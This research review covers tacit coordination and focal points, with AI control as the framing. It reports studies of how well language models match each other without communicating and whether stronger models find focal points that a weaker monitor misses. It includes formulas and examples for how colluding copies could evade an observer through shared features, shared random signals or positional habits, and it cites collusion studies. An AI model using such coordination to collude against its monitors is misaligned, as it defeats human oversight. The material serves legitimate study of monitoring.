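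In a hide-and-seek game, an observer who misses a feature can find the prize less often. Bacharach and Stahl consider three boxes: a white one marked Z, a white one marked X and an off-white one marked X. In their model, a hider who notices both the letters and the shades, and who thinks one step ahead, hides the prize in the white X box because it is the least conspicuous. A seeker who notices the same features and also thinks one step ahead opens that box and finds the prize every time. A seeker who notices only the letters can't tell the two X boxes apart, and finds the prize half the time.

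A lone hider can keep the seeker's chance down to one in three by choosing a box at random, without relying on the seeker's ignorance. Two players who have to match are in a harder position, because they will often choose different boxes if each chooses at random.

To include this in the illustrative model, suppose that an observer secretly bars one option before the players choose. The players succeed only if they match on another option. Suppose also that the observer knows how likely the players are to choose each option, and bars the one they are most likely to match on.

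| How each player chooses | Chance of a match | Chance of success after the observer bars one option |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same option | 100% | 0% |
| One of two options, equally often | 50% | 25% |
| One of three options, equally often | 33% | 22% |
| One of ten options, equally often | 10% | 9% |

No other way of choosing gives the players more than a 25% chance of success. Let m be the probability of the most likely option, which the observer bars. The remaining probabilities add up to 1 − m, and none is larger than m. The players' chance of success is the sum of the squares of these remaining probabilities. Each square is at most m times the probability itself, so the sum is at most m(1 − m), which is largest when m is 1/2, where it equals 1/4.

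The limit also holds when the players use different probabilities. If they choose option i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the same argument works with √(pᵢqᵢ) in place of the single probability, because these square roots add up to at most 1.

The limit holds only if the players have no shared random signal. If both could see a coin toss that the observer could not, they could agree in advance to choose one option on heads and another on tails. They would match every time, and the observer would stop them only half the time. With ten options and a shared ten-sided die, they would succeed 90% of the time.

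A subtle feature that the observer misses can serve a similar purpose, because it lets both players leave the obvious options and still arrive at the same place. Suppose the observer notices the feature with probability w, independently of the players, and bars the subtle option whenever it does. If it misses the feature, it bars an obvious option. The players succeed if both of them notice the feature and the observer does not, which gives a chance of roughly

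v²(1 − w).

| Chance that each player notices (v) | Chance that the observer notices (w) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 50% | 40.5% |
| 90% | 80% | 16.2% |

The success rate more than doubles from the first row to the second, where the players are better but the observer is the same. In the third row, the players are as good as in the second, but the observer is better too, and the players succeed less often than in the first row. Their success depends on the gap in ability between them and the observer, so their own ability is not enough to predict it.

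The formula leaves out pairs in which both players miss the feature but match by chance on an obvious option that the observer has not barred. With two obvious options, these pairs add 6 percentage points in the first row and less than half a point in each of the other rows.

Whenever there are two obvious options, the players can reach the 25% limit by tossing separate coins, even if the observer knows they are doing so. Only the second row beats that. Ignoring lucky matches on obvious options, players who each notice the feature 90% of the time beat 25% by using it only if the observer notices it less than about 69% of the time. If they each notice it 60% of the time, the observer must notice it less than about 31% of the time. Players who notice it half the time or less would do better to toss coins.

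These figures change if the players do not notice things independently. Two copies of one AI model would often notice or miss the same feature, so the chance that both notice it could be close to v instead of v². In the first row, that would raise their success from 18% to nearly 30%. But if the observer were an honest third copy, it would usually notice the feature too, and the players' success would fall close to zero.

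Noticing additional subtle features can also hurt the players. If they notice r subtle options that seem equally good, they have to choose among them at random, and their estimated success rate becomes v²(1 − w)/r. With v = 0.9 and w = 0.5, going from one such option to three reduces it from 40.5% to 13.5%. This estimate is somewhat too low, because an observer who sees all three options can still bar only one. Including matches on the two options the observer doesn't bar raises the success rate to 22.5%.

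A second subtle option can help the players when the observer would probably have noticed the first. With v = 0.9 and w = 0.8, adding an equally good option raises their success rate from 16.2% to 24.3%, again including matches that get past an observer who sees both options. The players match less often, but the observer can no longer stop every match by barring a single option.

### Matching makes players predictable

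Players who match often cannot also be hard to predict for an observer who knows their habits. Suppose two players choose independently, and each chooses option i with probability pᵢ. They match with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Let m be the largest of the probabilities. Each square is pᵢ multiplied by itself, so it is at most m times pᵢ. The whole sum is therefore at most

m(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …) = m,

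because the probabilities add up to 1. An observer who always guesses the most likely option will be right about either player with probability m, so the observer predicts each player at least as often as the players match.

On Schelling's grid of sixteen squares, for example, 24 of the 41 people checked the upper left corner. Two people drawn at random would both have checked it about a third of the time, while an observer who guessed that corner would have been right about a single person 59% of the time.

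The match rate also limits how well the observer can do. The sum includes the square of m, so m cannot be larger than the square root of the match rate. If two players match 81% of the time, an observer who knows their probabilities can predict each player's choice between 81% and 90% of the time.

The proof holds for any kind of focal point, however subtle, but it requires the observer to know the probabilities that apply to the particular choice the players face. For example, an observer who cannot see the players' shared coin will predict their choice correctly only half the time, even though the players always match each other.

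An observer can sometimes get the right probabilities from a tally of past choices. If the players face the same six numbers every day and always choose 37, the observer can learn to expect 37 without knowing that it is prime. The tally is of little use if the list changes. Players who chose 37 from 15, 21, 33, 37, 39 and 51 might next choose 23 from 14, 22, 23, 27, 35 and 49, because each is the only prime in its list. To predict that, the observer would have to work out the rule or show the new list to a copy of one of the players and see what it chose.

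## How well do language models coordinate without communicating, and do stronger ones do it better?

On simple questions, language models match each other's answers far more often than chance, and often about as well as people do. There is less evidence that stronger models coordinate better. In one bargaining game, a larger model coordinated much better than a smaller one, but longer reasoning did not reliably help, and researchers have hardly tested whether newer models coordinate better than older ones. Much of the agreement seems to come from habit, which doesn't necessarily increase with capability.

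The largest test is by Aharon and colleagues, who gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did the same pick, guess and coordinate tasks as the people, and for the last two were told in the prompt that their partner was another language model. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

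### How often the models matched

Aharon and colleagues scored the answers with the normalised coordination index from the human experiment, on which random choice scores about 1. On a question with five options, a model that always gave the same answer would score 5, and a model that gave one answer in 60 of 90 runs and a second answer in the other 30 would score 2.75.

The table shows average normalised scores for people and for two families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Llama column combines three of Meta's models with 70 billion parameters each, and the Qwen column two of Alibaba's with 72 billion each. The number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training, is a rough measure of its size.

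| Questions and task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

In the coordinate task, Llama did better than people at both sites, while Qwen did slightly better than the people in Amsterdam and slightly worse than those in Nottingham. On a five-option question, Llama's score of 2.50 would mean that two answers match half the time.

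The models' largest lead over people was in the pick task, where nobody had a reason to match answers. Asking people to coordinate raised their scores by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham. It raised Llama's by only 0.22 and 0.29, and Qwen's by 0.15 at both sites. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from answers they would have given anyway, whereas people agreed mostly because they thought about a partner.

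### The order of the options

Some of this agreement may come from the order of the options rather than their content. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose the first option listed, explaining that another model would probably do the same. That rule is sensible if both players see the options in the same order, but it fails if the orders differ.

Because each question had only three orders, a model that always names the first of five options can still score high. About a third of all pairs of runs used the same order, and in those pairs the answers always match. In the other pairs, they match one time in five, when the two random orders happen to start with the same option. Overall, the model would match itself about 46% of the time, for a normalised score of about 2.3. A family of such models would score the same if they all saw the same three orders.

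That is roughly what Llama and Qwen scored in the coordinate task. On some questions the models favoured a particular option wherever it appeared, so they did not always choose by position. But we cannot tell from the averages alone how much of their success came from noticing something about the options. Comparing only runs that listed the options in different orders would settle this, because a model that chose purely by position would then score about 1.

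A habit of choosing by order could still matter for AI control, because two models that read the same document in the same order could use "the first one" as a focal point. A monitor could easily anticipate this, though.

### Why mixed groups match less

When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss, the models compared less favourably with people. They still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

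A small example shows why pooling lowers the score. One family names option A 80% of the time and option B 20% of the time, and a second family does the reverse. Within either family, two answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one answer comes from each family, they match with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In an equal mixture, half of all pairs come from a single family and half from both, so the chance of a match is

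½ × 0.68 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.50.

Mixing two equally large groups cannot raise the match rate above the average of their separate rates. If the groups choose option *i* with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, the mixture's match rate is that average minus a quarter of the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)². The two are equal only when pᵢ = qᵢ for every option.

The pooled score is in some ways the fairer comparison with people. A sample of 50 people already mixes different tastes, with each person answering once. Testing one family of models is more like asking two or three people the same question dozens of times. Aharon and colleagues write that people remained ahead of single families on the Nottingham guess and coordinate tasks. But the averages they report for Llama and Qwen support this only for Qwen on the coordinate task, where it scored 2.14 and people scored 2.18.

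People and models also coordinated poorly with each other. In samples that combined people with GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two OpenAI models, the coordinate score was 0.54 lower than for people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones.

### How much the wording matters

Aharon and colleagues tested three kinds of advice in the prompt. One was for the models to imagine that they and their partner were from Amsterdam or Nottingham. This advice raised Qwen's coordinate score from 1.92 to 2.80 on the Amsterdam questions, and Llama's from 2.50 to 2.66 on the Nottingham ones. With it, the mixed group of models matched or beat people at both sites.

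The other two kinds of advice were less dependable. Advice to choose an option entirely different from the others lowered Qwen's Nottingham score from 2.14 to 1.69. Explaining uniqueness, centrality and the other features from Kraus and colleagues lowered Llama's from 2.50 to 2.05, below the human score.

One added sentence could therefore change a model's score by more than the difference between Llama and Qwen. If researchers compare a weaker model with a stronger one using only one wording, they may be measuring how well that wording suits each model.

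Advice to look for a focal point can also mislead when there isn't one. In another part of the study, a model had to predict from a terrain map where searchers had found each of 65 missing hikers. The best prompt about landmarks and human behaviour reduced the average error by only 11 metres. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker ended up near a prominent feature, the same prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. In the remaining cases, prompts of this kind usually made the predictions worse.

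### Do larger models coordinate better?

Aharon and colleagues gave the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They published each model's scores but drew no conclusion about whether size affects them. Their clearest evidence that size helps comes from a bargaining game.

The game's board has a square for each of two players, blue and orange, and several discs with different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they assign a disc to the same player, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. An obvious focal point is to give each disc to the nearer player, but a player who wants more may also claim the discs nearer the other player.

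The two GPT-oss models played blue, and Aharon and colleagues paired their moves with choices that university students had made as orange in an earlier experiment. The table shows the mean payoffs for the 20B and 120B models with different instructions added to the prompt.

| Added instruction | Human partner, with 20B | Human partner, with 120B | Model, 20B | Model, 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.81 | 32.03 | 28.47 | 28.53 |
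| Maximise your own payoff | 15.00 | 31.51 | 25.25 | 27.32 |
| Maximise the joint payoff | 18.10 | 32.89 | 29.93 | 29.10 |
| Anticipate the other player's moves and prefer discs they are unlikely to take | 26.44 | 33.26 | 24.27 | 28.38 |

Without an added instruction, the larger model raised the two players' combined payoff from about 47 to about 61, and nearly all of the gain went to the human. The rules help explain this, because a player that avoids disputes helps its partner much more than itself. If both players claim a disc worth 10, each loses 2. If the model gives way instead, the human gets 10 and the model gets nothing, which leaves the human 12 points better off and the model only 2.

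The human partner did better with the larger model under every instruction, even when the model was told to maximise its own payoff. This consistency is more convincing than a difference under a single prompt. But the comparison covers only two models from one developer, and they may differ in more than size. Telling the smaller model to anticipate the other player also produced much of the same benefit, raising the human's payoff from 18.81 to 26.44.

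A simple program did better than either model. When it played blue and gave every disc to the nearer player, the program and its human partner earned 65.6 between them, compared with 60.8 for a language model with a human partner and 51.5 for two people. The human partner's share was 33.9, only slightly more than with the larger model, so a still stronger model has little room to prove a better partner. The game can show that a model has learned to respect an obvious focal point, but not that it can find a subtle one.

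### Does more reasoning help?

Users can set the GPT-oss models to low, medium or high reasoning effort, which changes how much the model writes before it answers. Aharon and colleagues found no clear evidence that more effort improved coordination on the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions, and sometimes more effort lowered the scores. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an increasingly elaborate justification and then defaulted to the first option in a randomly ordered list.

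The bargaining game gave a similar result. With no added instruction, the human partner's mean payoff was 24.88 at low effort, 26.75 at medium and 24.61 at high. The model's own payoff barely changed, from 28.20 to 28.32 to 28.98. These averages combine the larger and smaller models, which differed from each other much more than any two effort levels did.

This fits cognitive hierarchy theory, in which the first step of reasoning about a partner helps most and later steps add little. Extra reasoning can even hurt if it leads a model to make an unusual choice for a clever reason that its partner does not find.

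TBay Labs reported early, informal results on the first of those steps in an undated post, *Research update*. In its tests of Llama models, written reasoning worsened coordination in small models and began to improve it at about 70 billion parameters. At about 405 billion, models that reasoned in writing also did better than a control condition.

TBay Labs does not define that control condition, so the baseline that the larger models beat is unclear. If the control let models answer freely, with no reason to match, then models below 405 billion parameters agreed more by habit than by reasoning about each other. The threshold would mean something else if the control was a different task. Some models also wrote out reasoning in the condition meant to exclude it, which makes the effect of reasoning harder to measure.

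TBay Labs compared written reasoning with none, while Aharon and colleagues compared more reasoning with less, so their results do not contradict each other. A model may need to be fairly large before it benefits from thinking about its partner, and may then gain little from thinking for longer. Neither set of results is strong enough to establish this.

### Are newer models better?

Aharon and colleagues also put the 28 questions to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, as a smaller addition to their main test. They published the scores but drew no conclusion about whether newer models coordinate better. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro appear to be among the newest models in any published focal-point test, so there is no direct evidence about models released in late 2026.

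*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is a much larger study, but it is less relevant than it looks. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the games classed as coordination, the models' success rates ranged from 62% to 85%, with a standard deviation of only about 6% of the mean. The most expensive model cost about 30 times as much per trial as the cheapest, but Affonso found no detectable difference in strategic competence between price levels.

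This may not mean that the ability to coordinate has levelled off, because only one of the six coordination games was about focal points, and Affonso gives no separate result for it. In two of the others, the players preferred to match on different options. In another, matching pennies, one player won by matching and the other by not matching, so a high match rate would not have been a success for both.

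The players could also see what had happened in earlier rounds. The nine strongest models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, played only against fixed strategies, such as always choosing the same option, and only once in each combination. A model can match such a partner by repeating the partner's last choice, without considering which option stands out. The narrow range of scores is therefore little evidence of how well the models find focal points.

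The study found much larger differences in cooperation. In games where each player could gain by exploiting the other, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Rates fell over successive generations of OpenAI's small models and rose over those of Google's Flash models. A newer model may thus behave quite differently towards a partner without being better or worse at finding a focal point.

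A smaller, informal test did use focal points. In *Can LLMs Coordinate?*, the experimenter gave five leading models of 2025 the same 75 short prompts, such as "an island" or "a surprising word". Each model earned a point for every other model that gave exactly the same answer, up to 4 points per prompt.

| Model | Average matches per prompt, out of 4 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.71 |
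| Grok 4 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.64 |

Across all the prompts, pairs of models gave the same answer about 43% of the time. All five models answered "7" when asked for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" when asked for a minor lake. When asked for an unusual phrase, four gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a famous sentence from linguistics.

GPT-5 beat the joint runners-up by only 10 points over the whole test. Four prompts could produce that lead, so it is weak evidence that GPT-5 coordinates better. Some answers suggest that a model misunderstood the prompt. For example, one model replied to "A rich man" with "and a poor man", as though completing a phrase.

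The test had no baseline in which the models answered the same prompts without trying to match. Ballestero and colleagues found that copies of one model can agree more than half the time out of habit alone. Models from different developers probably share fewer habits, but without the baseline we cannot tell how much of the 43% came from coordination.

In the discussion below the post, the experimenter quoted reasoning in which Claude looked for a "Schelling point answer", although the prompt had not used that term. This shows that Claude recognised the kind of game it was playing, but not that recognising it changed its answer. People also favour 7 when they have no need to match, so the models may have agreed on it out of habit rather than by working out how to coordinate.

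Easy prompts also leave stronger models no room to improve. If five models from 2025 already agree on a number between 1 and 10, a stronger model cannot do better. Any improvement would have to appear on prompts where the models' answers varied, or in games that rule out the obvious answers. In a small 2025 test, copies of one model coordinated much worse once the testers barred the obvious choices.

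### When players need to do different things

Thinking alike helps models in a matching game, but it can hurt them when they need to act differently. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers problem, a classic computer science puzzle. Five players sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, no one can get a second fork, which is called a deadlock.

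Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran groups of five copies of the same model, with all the copies acting at once and no messages between them.

| Player | Games that ended in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |

Every model deadlocked more often than players who chose at random. But each figure comes from only 20 or 30 games, and GPT-5.2's result could be due to chance. Hasan and BusiReddyGari warn against reading the order of the models as a ranking of capability. Random players also ate less than some of the models, at about 0.30 meals per time step as a group, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2 and 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.5.

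Players can avoid deadlock by following a rule that gives them different roles. When the prompt told players in even-numbered seats to reach right first and those in odd-numbered seats to reach left first, Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate fell from 90% to zero. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought it to zero, though a single round hardly helped. Copies of the model could follow a rule that worked for everyone but did not reliably find one without help.

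*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) reports a related problem in a number game. In each round, every player in a group submits a number, and the group has 15 rounds to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much, but they never see each other's numbers.

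Suppose three players' numbers add up to 20 more than the target. If each player subtracts 20, the total drops by 60 and ends up 40 too low. If each then adds 40, it ends up 80 too high. The group would do better if one player made the whole correction and the other two kept their numbers, but that requires settling which player makes it.

Human groups partly solved this by having some players stay put. In groups of 10 to 17, 19% of people kept the same number throughout a game in which they learned the exact error, but none of the models did. Human groups corrected about 77% of the error in their total on average, while groups of models corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot.

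With two or three players and exact feedback, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while groups in which every player was the same model needed between 5.0 and 11.3. When the feedback was only "too high" or "too low", every model was faster than people, needing between 6.7 and 9.0 rounds compared with 9.3. The models had trouble using the extra information in exact feedback without all reacting to it at once. They also improved little from one game to the next, while people usually got faster.

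Small groups that mixed different models did especially badly with exact feedback, taking 13.8 rounds on average. Mixing models was therefore not enough to produce the useful differences in roles that human groups developed.

Maini and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all several generations behind current models. They also successfully trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often, which suggests that developers can change the tendency to switch constantly. Their results describe how those models behaved and don't establish a lasting limit on language models.

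Groups can also do poorly for reasons other than a lack of skill. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put copies of the same model in groups of ten and gave them tasks that required information held by other copies. The copies could message each other, so this was not a test of focal points. They lost nothing by sharing, and the prompt told every copy to maximise the group's total revenue.

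Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to the group's results (correlation 0.16). OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a program that played perfectly, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues had a program do part of the work. o3 reached 95% of the perfect score when the program answered every request for information, but only 15% when the program made the requests and o3 had to answer them.

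The copies of o3 could therefore do the tasks but often failed to share what the others needed. A low score on a group task can understate a model's ability, so researchers studying whether strong models could coordinate against a monitor need to distinguish ability from willingness.

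## Do stronger models find focal points that people and weaker models miss?

No published study has shown that strong models share focal points that weaker models cannot anticipate. Models do settle on options that people pass over, but habit explains most of the known cases at least as well as insight. The better evidence that ability matters is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and that the newest models write game strategies that work well together even when different developers built the models. But neither result comes from asking a weaker model to predict what two stronger models will choose.

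### Insight or a different habit?

The closest direct evidence comes from individual questions on which Aharon and colleagues compared models' answers with earlier human answers. One Nottingham question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People mostly guessed that others would choose 2000, with 1981 next. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

Any model that can spot that 1979 is prime can also see that 2000 is just as distinctive, so arithmetic alone doesn't make 1979 the focal point. Aharon and colleagues don't report that larger models chose 1979 more often than smaller ones. The answer shows that models and people look at different features of a number, but it doesn't show that stronger models notice features that weaker ones miss.

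On three other questions, the models' choice changed when the prompt included advice. In the first two rows of the table, the advice was to choose something entirely different from the other options. In the third, it was to answer as a person from Nottingham.

| Options | People's favourite when matching | Models without advice | Models with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada, Ontario | Florida | Usually the first one listed | Ontario, the only one outside the United States |
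| Win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing, a trophy | Money | Most often chocolate | Nothing, the only option without a prize |
| Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night, Wednesday evening | Saturday night | Split between two options | Saturday night |

The prompt supplied the rule that leads to the clever answers, Ontario and "win nothing". People could surely have found them too, and had a popular alternative that worked as well or better. On the normalised coordination index, people scored 2.88 out of 5 on the places and the advised models scored 2.86. On the prizes, people scored 4.33, while the models scored 2.71 without advice and 3.25 with it.

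GPT-oss-120B at high reasoning effort came closest to finding a private focal point. When advised to answer as someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league. A model that didn't know this could not have followed the same reasoning, while two copies that both recalled it would have matched. But the prompt described the partner as a person from Nottingham, and people there expected each other to say 2000, so the extra knowledge made the model a worse partner.

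### How far apart are people and models?

The drops of 0.54 (Amsterdam) and 0.87 (Nottingham) from adding GPT-oss-120B's answers to people's left both coordinate scores at about 1.31. It is possible to work out roughly what this means for a person paired with the model. If half the combined sample came from each, then a quarter of all pairs were two people, a quarter were two answers from the model, and half were one of each. People alone scored 2.18 in Nottingham, and the model alone must have scored at least about 1, the score for random choice. The mixed pairs can therefore have scored at most

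(1.31 − ¼ × 2.18 − ¼ × 1) / ½ = 1.03.

So on the Nottingham questions, a person and the model matched about as often as they would by chance, or less often. The same calculation for Amsterdam gives an upper limit of about 1.2.

Much of this gap disappeared when the prompt advised the model to answer as a local person. Adding the model then lowered the score by only 0.09 in Amsterdam and 0.49 in Nottingham. The advice didn't make the model more capable, so part of the gap must have come from which features the model attended to. Bacharach's distinction between noticing a feature and being able to notice it applies here, and it may also apply to a weak monitor. A monitor that overlooks a focal point might find it if somebody suggests where to look.

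Open-ended questions are a broader test because the players must think of the options themselves. Ballestero and colleagues compared 16 models with about 300 Americans on 12 such questions. Two different models gave the same answer 36% of the time when any answer would do and 52% when the goal was to match, both well above the rates for two people in the same tasks. Ballestero and colleagues also cite work by Shur-Ofry, Jiang, Wenger and others that found models often produce similar text in open-ended writing.

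Models agree with each other, but often on a different answer from the one people choose. When they had to match, people and models had the same most common answer on only four of the 12 questions. Those answers were blue, rose, pizza and honesty. The table shows some of the questions where they differed.

| Question | People's favourite when matching | Models' favourite when matching |
|---|---|---|
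| Car manufacturer | Ford, 47% | Toyota, 98% |
| City | New York, 50% | Paris, 53% |
| Letter | A, 73% | E, 50% |
| Month | November, 36% | January, 51% |
| Positive number | 2, 33% | 1, 79% |

The letter E, the most common in English text, is the best candidate for a focal point that the models found through insight. They named it only 8% of the time when they could choose freely. When they were trying to match, they chose E more often, but another 46% of their answers were A, the first letter of the alphabet. Because the models were split between two good rules, two answers drawn from the whole pool of models would match about 46% of the time, compared with 54% for people, who mostly said A.

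When asked to choose a month, people probably had a focal point that the models lacked, because the models weren't given the date. People took the survey on 24 November, and many seem to have chosen November because it was the current month.

The Toyota result shows that even small models can find a focal point that most people would miss. The 16 models ranged from ones with 8 billion parameters to leading models of 2025. Toyota received 98% of all their answers, so every model must have named it well over half the time.

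### Do stronger models make the same mistakes?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether models become more alike as they become more capable. Counting how often they agree would not answer this, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The paper introduces a measure called CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, which subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

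CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the match probability used in earlier sections, averaged over a set of multiple-choice questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models would reach if they had the same accuracy and spread their wrong answers evenly. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

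a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1. Suppose two pairs of models answer the same number of four-option questions, 100 per model. Each model in the first pair gets 70 right, and each model in the second pair gets 90 right.

| | Pair with 70 right each | Pair with 90 right each |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 82 |
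| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 0 |
| Only one right | 30 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 64% | 84% |
| Expected agreement | 52% | 81.3% |
| CAPA | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The more accurate pair agrees far more often, but the less accurate pair is more alike once accuracy is taken out.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers, so that shared ancestry would not distort the result. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets, and question difficulty explained little of this rise. The rise was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests. This suggests that training methods, as well as ability, contribute to the trend.

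*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result using a simpler measure, how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. By this measure, the less accurate pair in the table would agree 9 times out of 15, or 60%, compared with 33% by chance. In the study, the rate was substantially higher for more accurate models and for models that shared a developer or a base architecture. Both studies are from 2025, so they cover none of the models released this year.

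Kim and colleagues also point out a weakness that affects both measures. Some wrong answers are closer to being right than others, and accurate models may prefer those. Suppose a question has ten options, and two strong models can each rule out all but the right answer and one tempting wrong one. Each independently gives the right answer 70% of the time and the tempting one 30% of the time, so they agree with probability

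0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

CAPA assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over all nine wrong options, which gives an expected agreement of 0.50 and a score of (0.58 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.16. A weaker pair with the same accuracy whose mistakes were spread this way would score 0. The strong pair looks more alike only because both models have eliminated the bad answers. This could explain some of the reported trend, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

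### From shared mistakes to shared focal points

Even if the whole trend is real, it is only indirect evidence about focal points. A model taking a test tries to answer correctly, while a coordination game usually has no correct answer and the aim is to match a partner. Similar mistakes show that two models tend to pick the same options without considering each other. That tendency could help them coordinate, but it doesn't show that they could recognise a good meeting point and choose it on purpose.

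Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy with each other, so their main result can't show whether a weak model would make the same mistakes as a strong pair, or could predict them. Stronger models also have fewer mistakes to share. In the example above, the 90% pair gives the same wrong answer to two questions in 100, and the 70% pair to nine. Similarity could rise considerably while the number of shared mistakes falls.

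Another experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that weak models can get some questions right that stronger ones get wrong. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on correct answers to 15 language tasks, and compared them with smaller models of 1 to 3 billion that had also been trained on the tasks. Adding the questions that only the smaller model got right would have raised the larger one's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on average. This gain is small, but it means a weaker monitor may sometimes detect something that stronger models miss.

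### Ability, training data or family?

Two strong models can share a focal point for at least three reasons. Both may be able to work out something that weaker models can't. They may have learned from much of the same text, as nearly all large language models have. Or they may belong to the same family and share a developer, training methods and perhaps a base model.

The reason a model finds a focal point determines who else can find it. If the cause is ability, a strong model from another developer could anticipate the choice, but a small model from the same developer could not. If the cause is common training data, as it probably is for Toyota, small models could anticipate it too. If the cause is model family, a small model from the same family might do better than a much stronger model from another, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which would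 pass on tendencies as well as skills.

Model family clearly affects how often two models make the same choice. In a study of collusion, Tan and colleagues found that two copies of Qwen3-8B matched 30% of the time and two copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 64% of the time, but a copy of Qwen3-8B and a copy of Gemma 3 27B matched only about 5% of the time. Across 14 models, they found no tendency for more capable ones to collude more.

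Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, show how arbitrary a family's preferences can be. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. She can also switch a light on or off for free, but the players have never agreed on what the light means. If Bob is as likely to misread it as to read it correctly, the signal is worth

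½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0,

so removing the wall is the better choice.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read it as dog, and in its written reasoning each model treated its own reading as the usual or natural one. When Hayler and colleagues had models write programs to play the game, the programs also used conflicting rules, though each rule was reasonable. Some programs sorted both pairs of words alphabetically, so they paired cat with on. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, and paired cat with off. In German, the alphabetical order of the animals would reverse, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

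Gemini's convention was a sort of private focal point, since it let two copies coordinate while GPT-5.2 guessed wrong. But finding it took no special ability, and anyone could have learned it by watching a few games. GPT-5.2 had no reliable convention even with itself. When the prompt explained that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from 75%, and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw.

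More capable models did not reliably do better in this game. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking mostly did not. Among newer models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

The best and newest evidence for ability comes from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), which returned to the question with stronger models and let them test and revise their programs before playing. Each program practised only against itself, then played with a program that the same model had written in a separate run, without access to the first. The table gives average scores for the 16-card version of Yokai, a cooperative card game.

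| Model | Program paired with itself | Program paired with one from a separate run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

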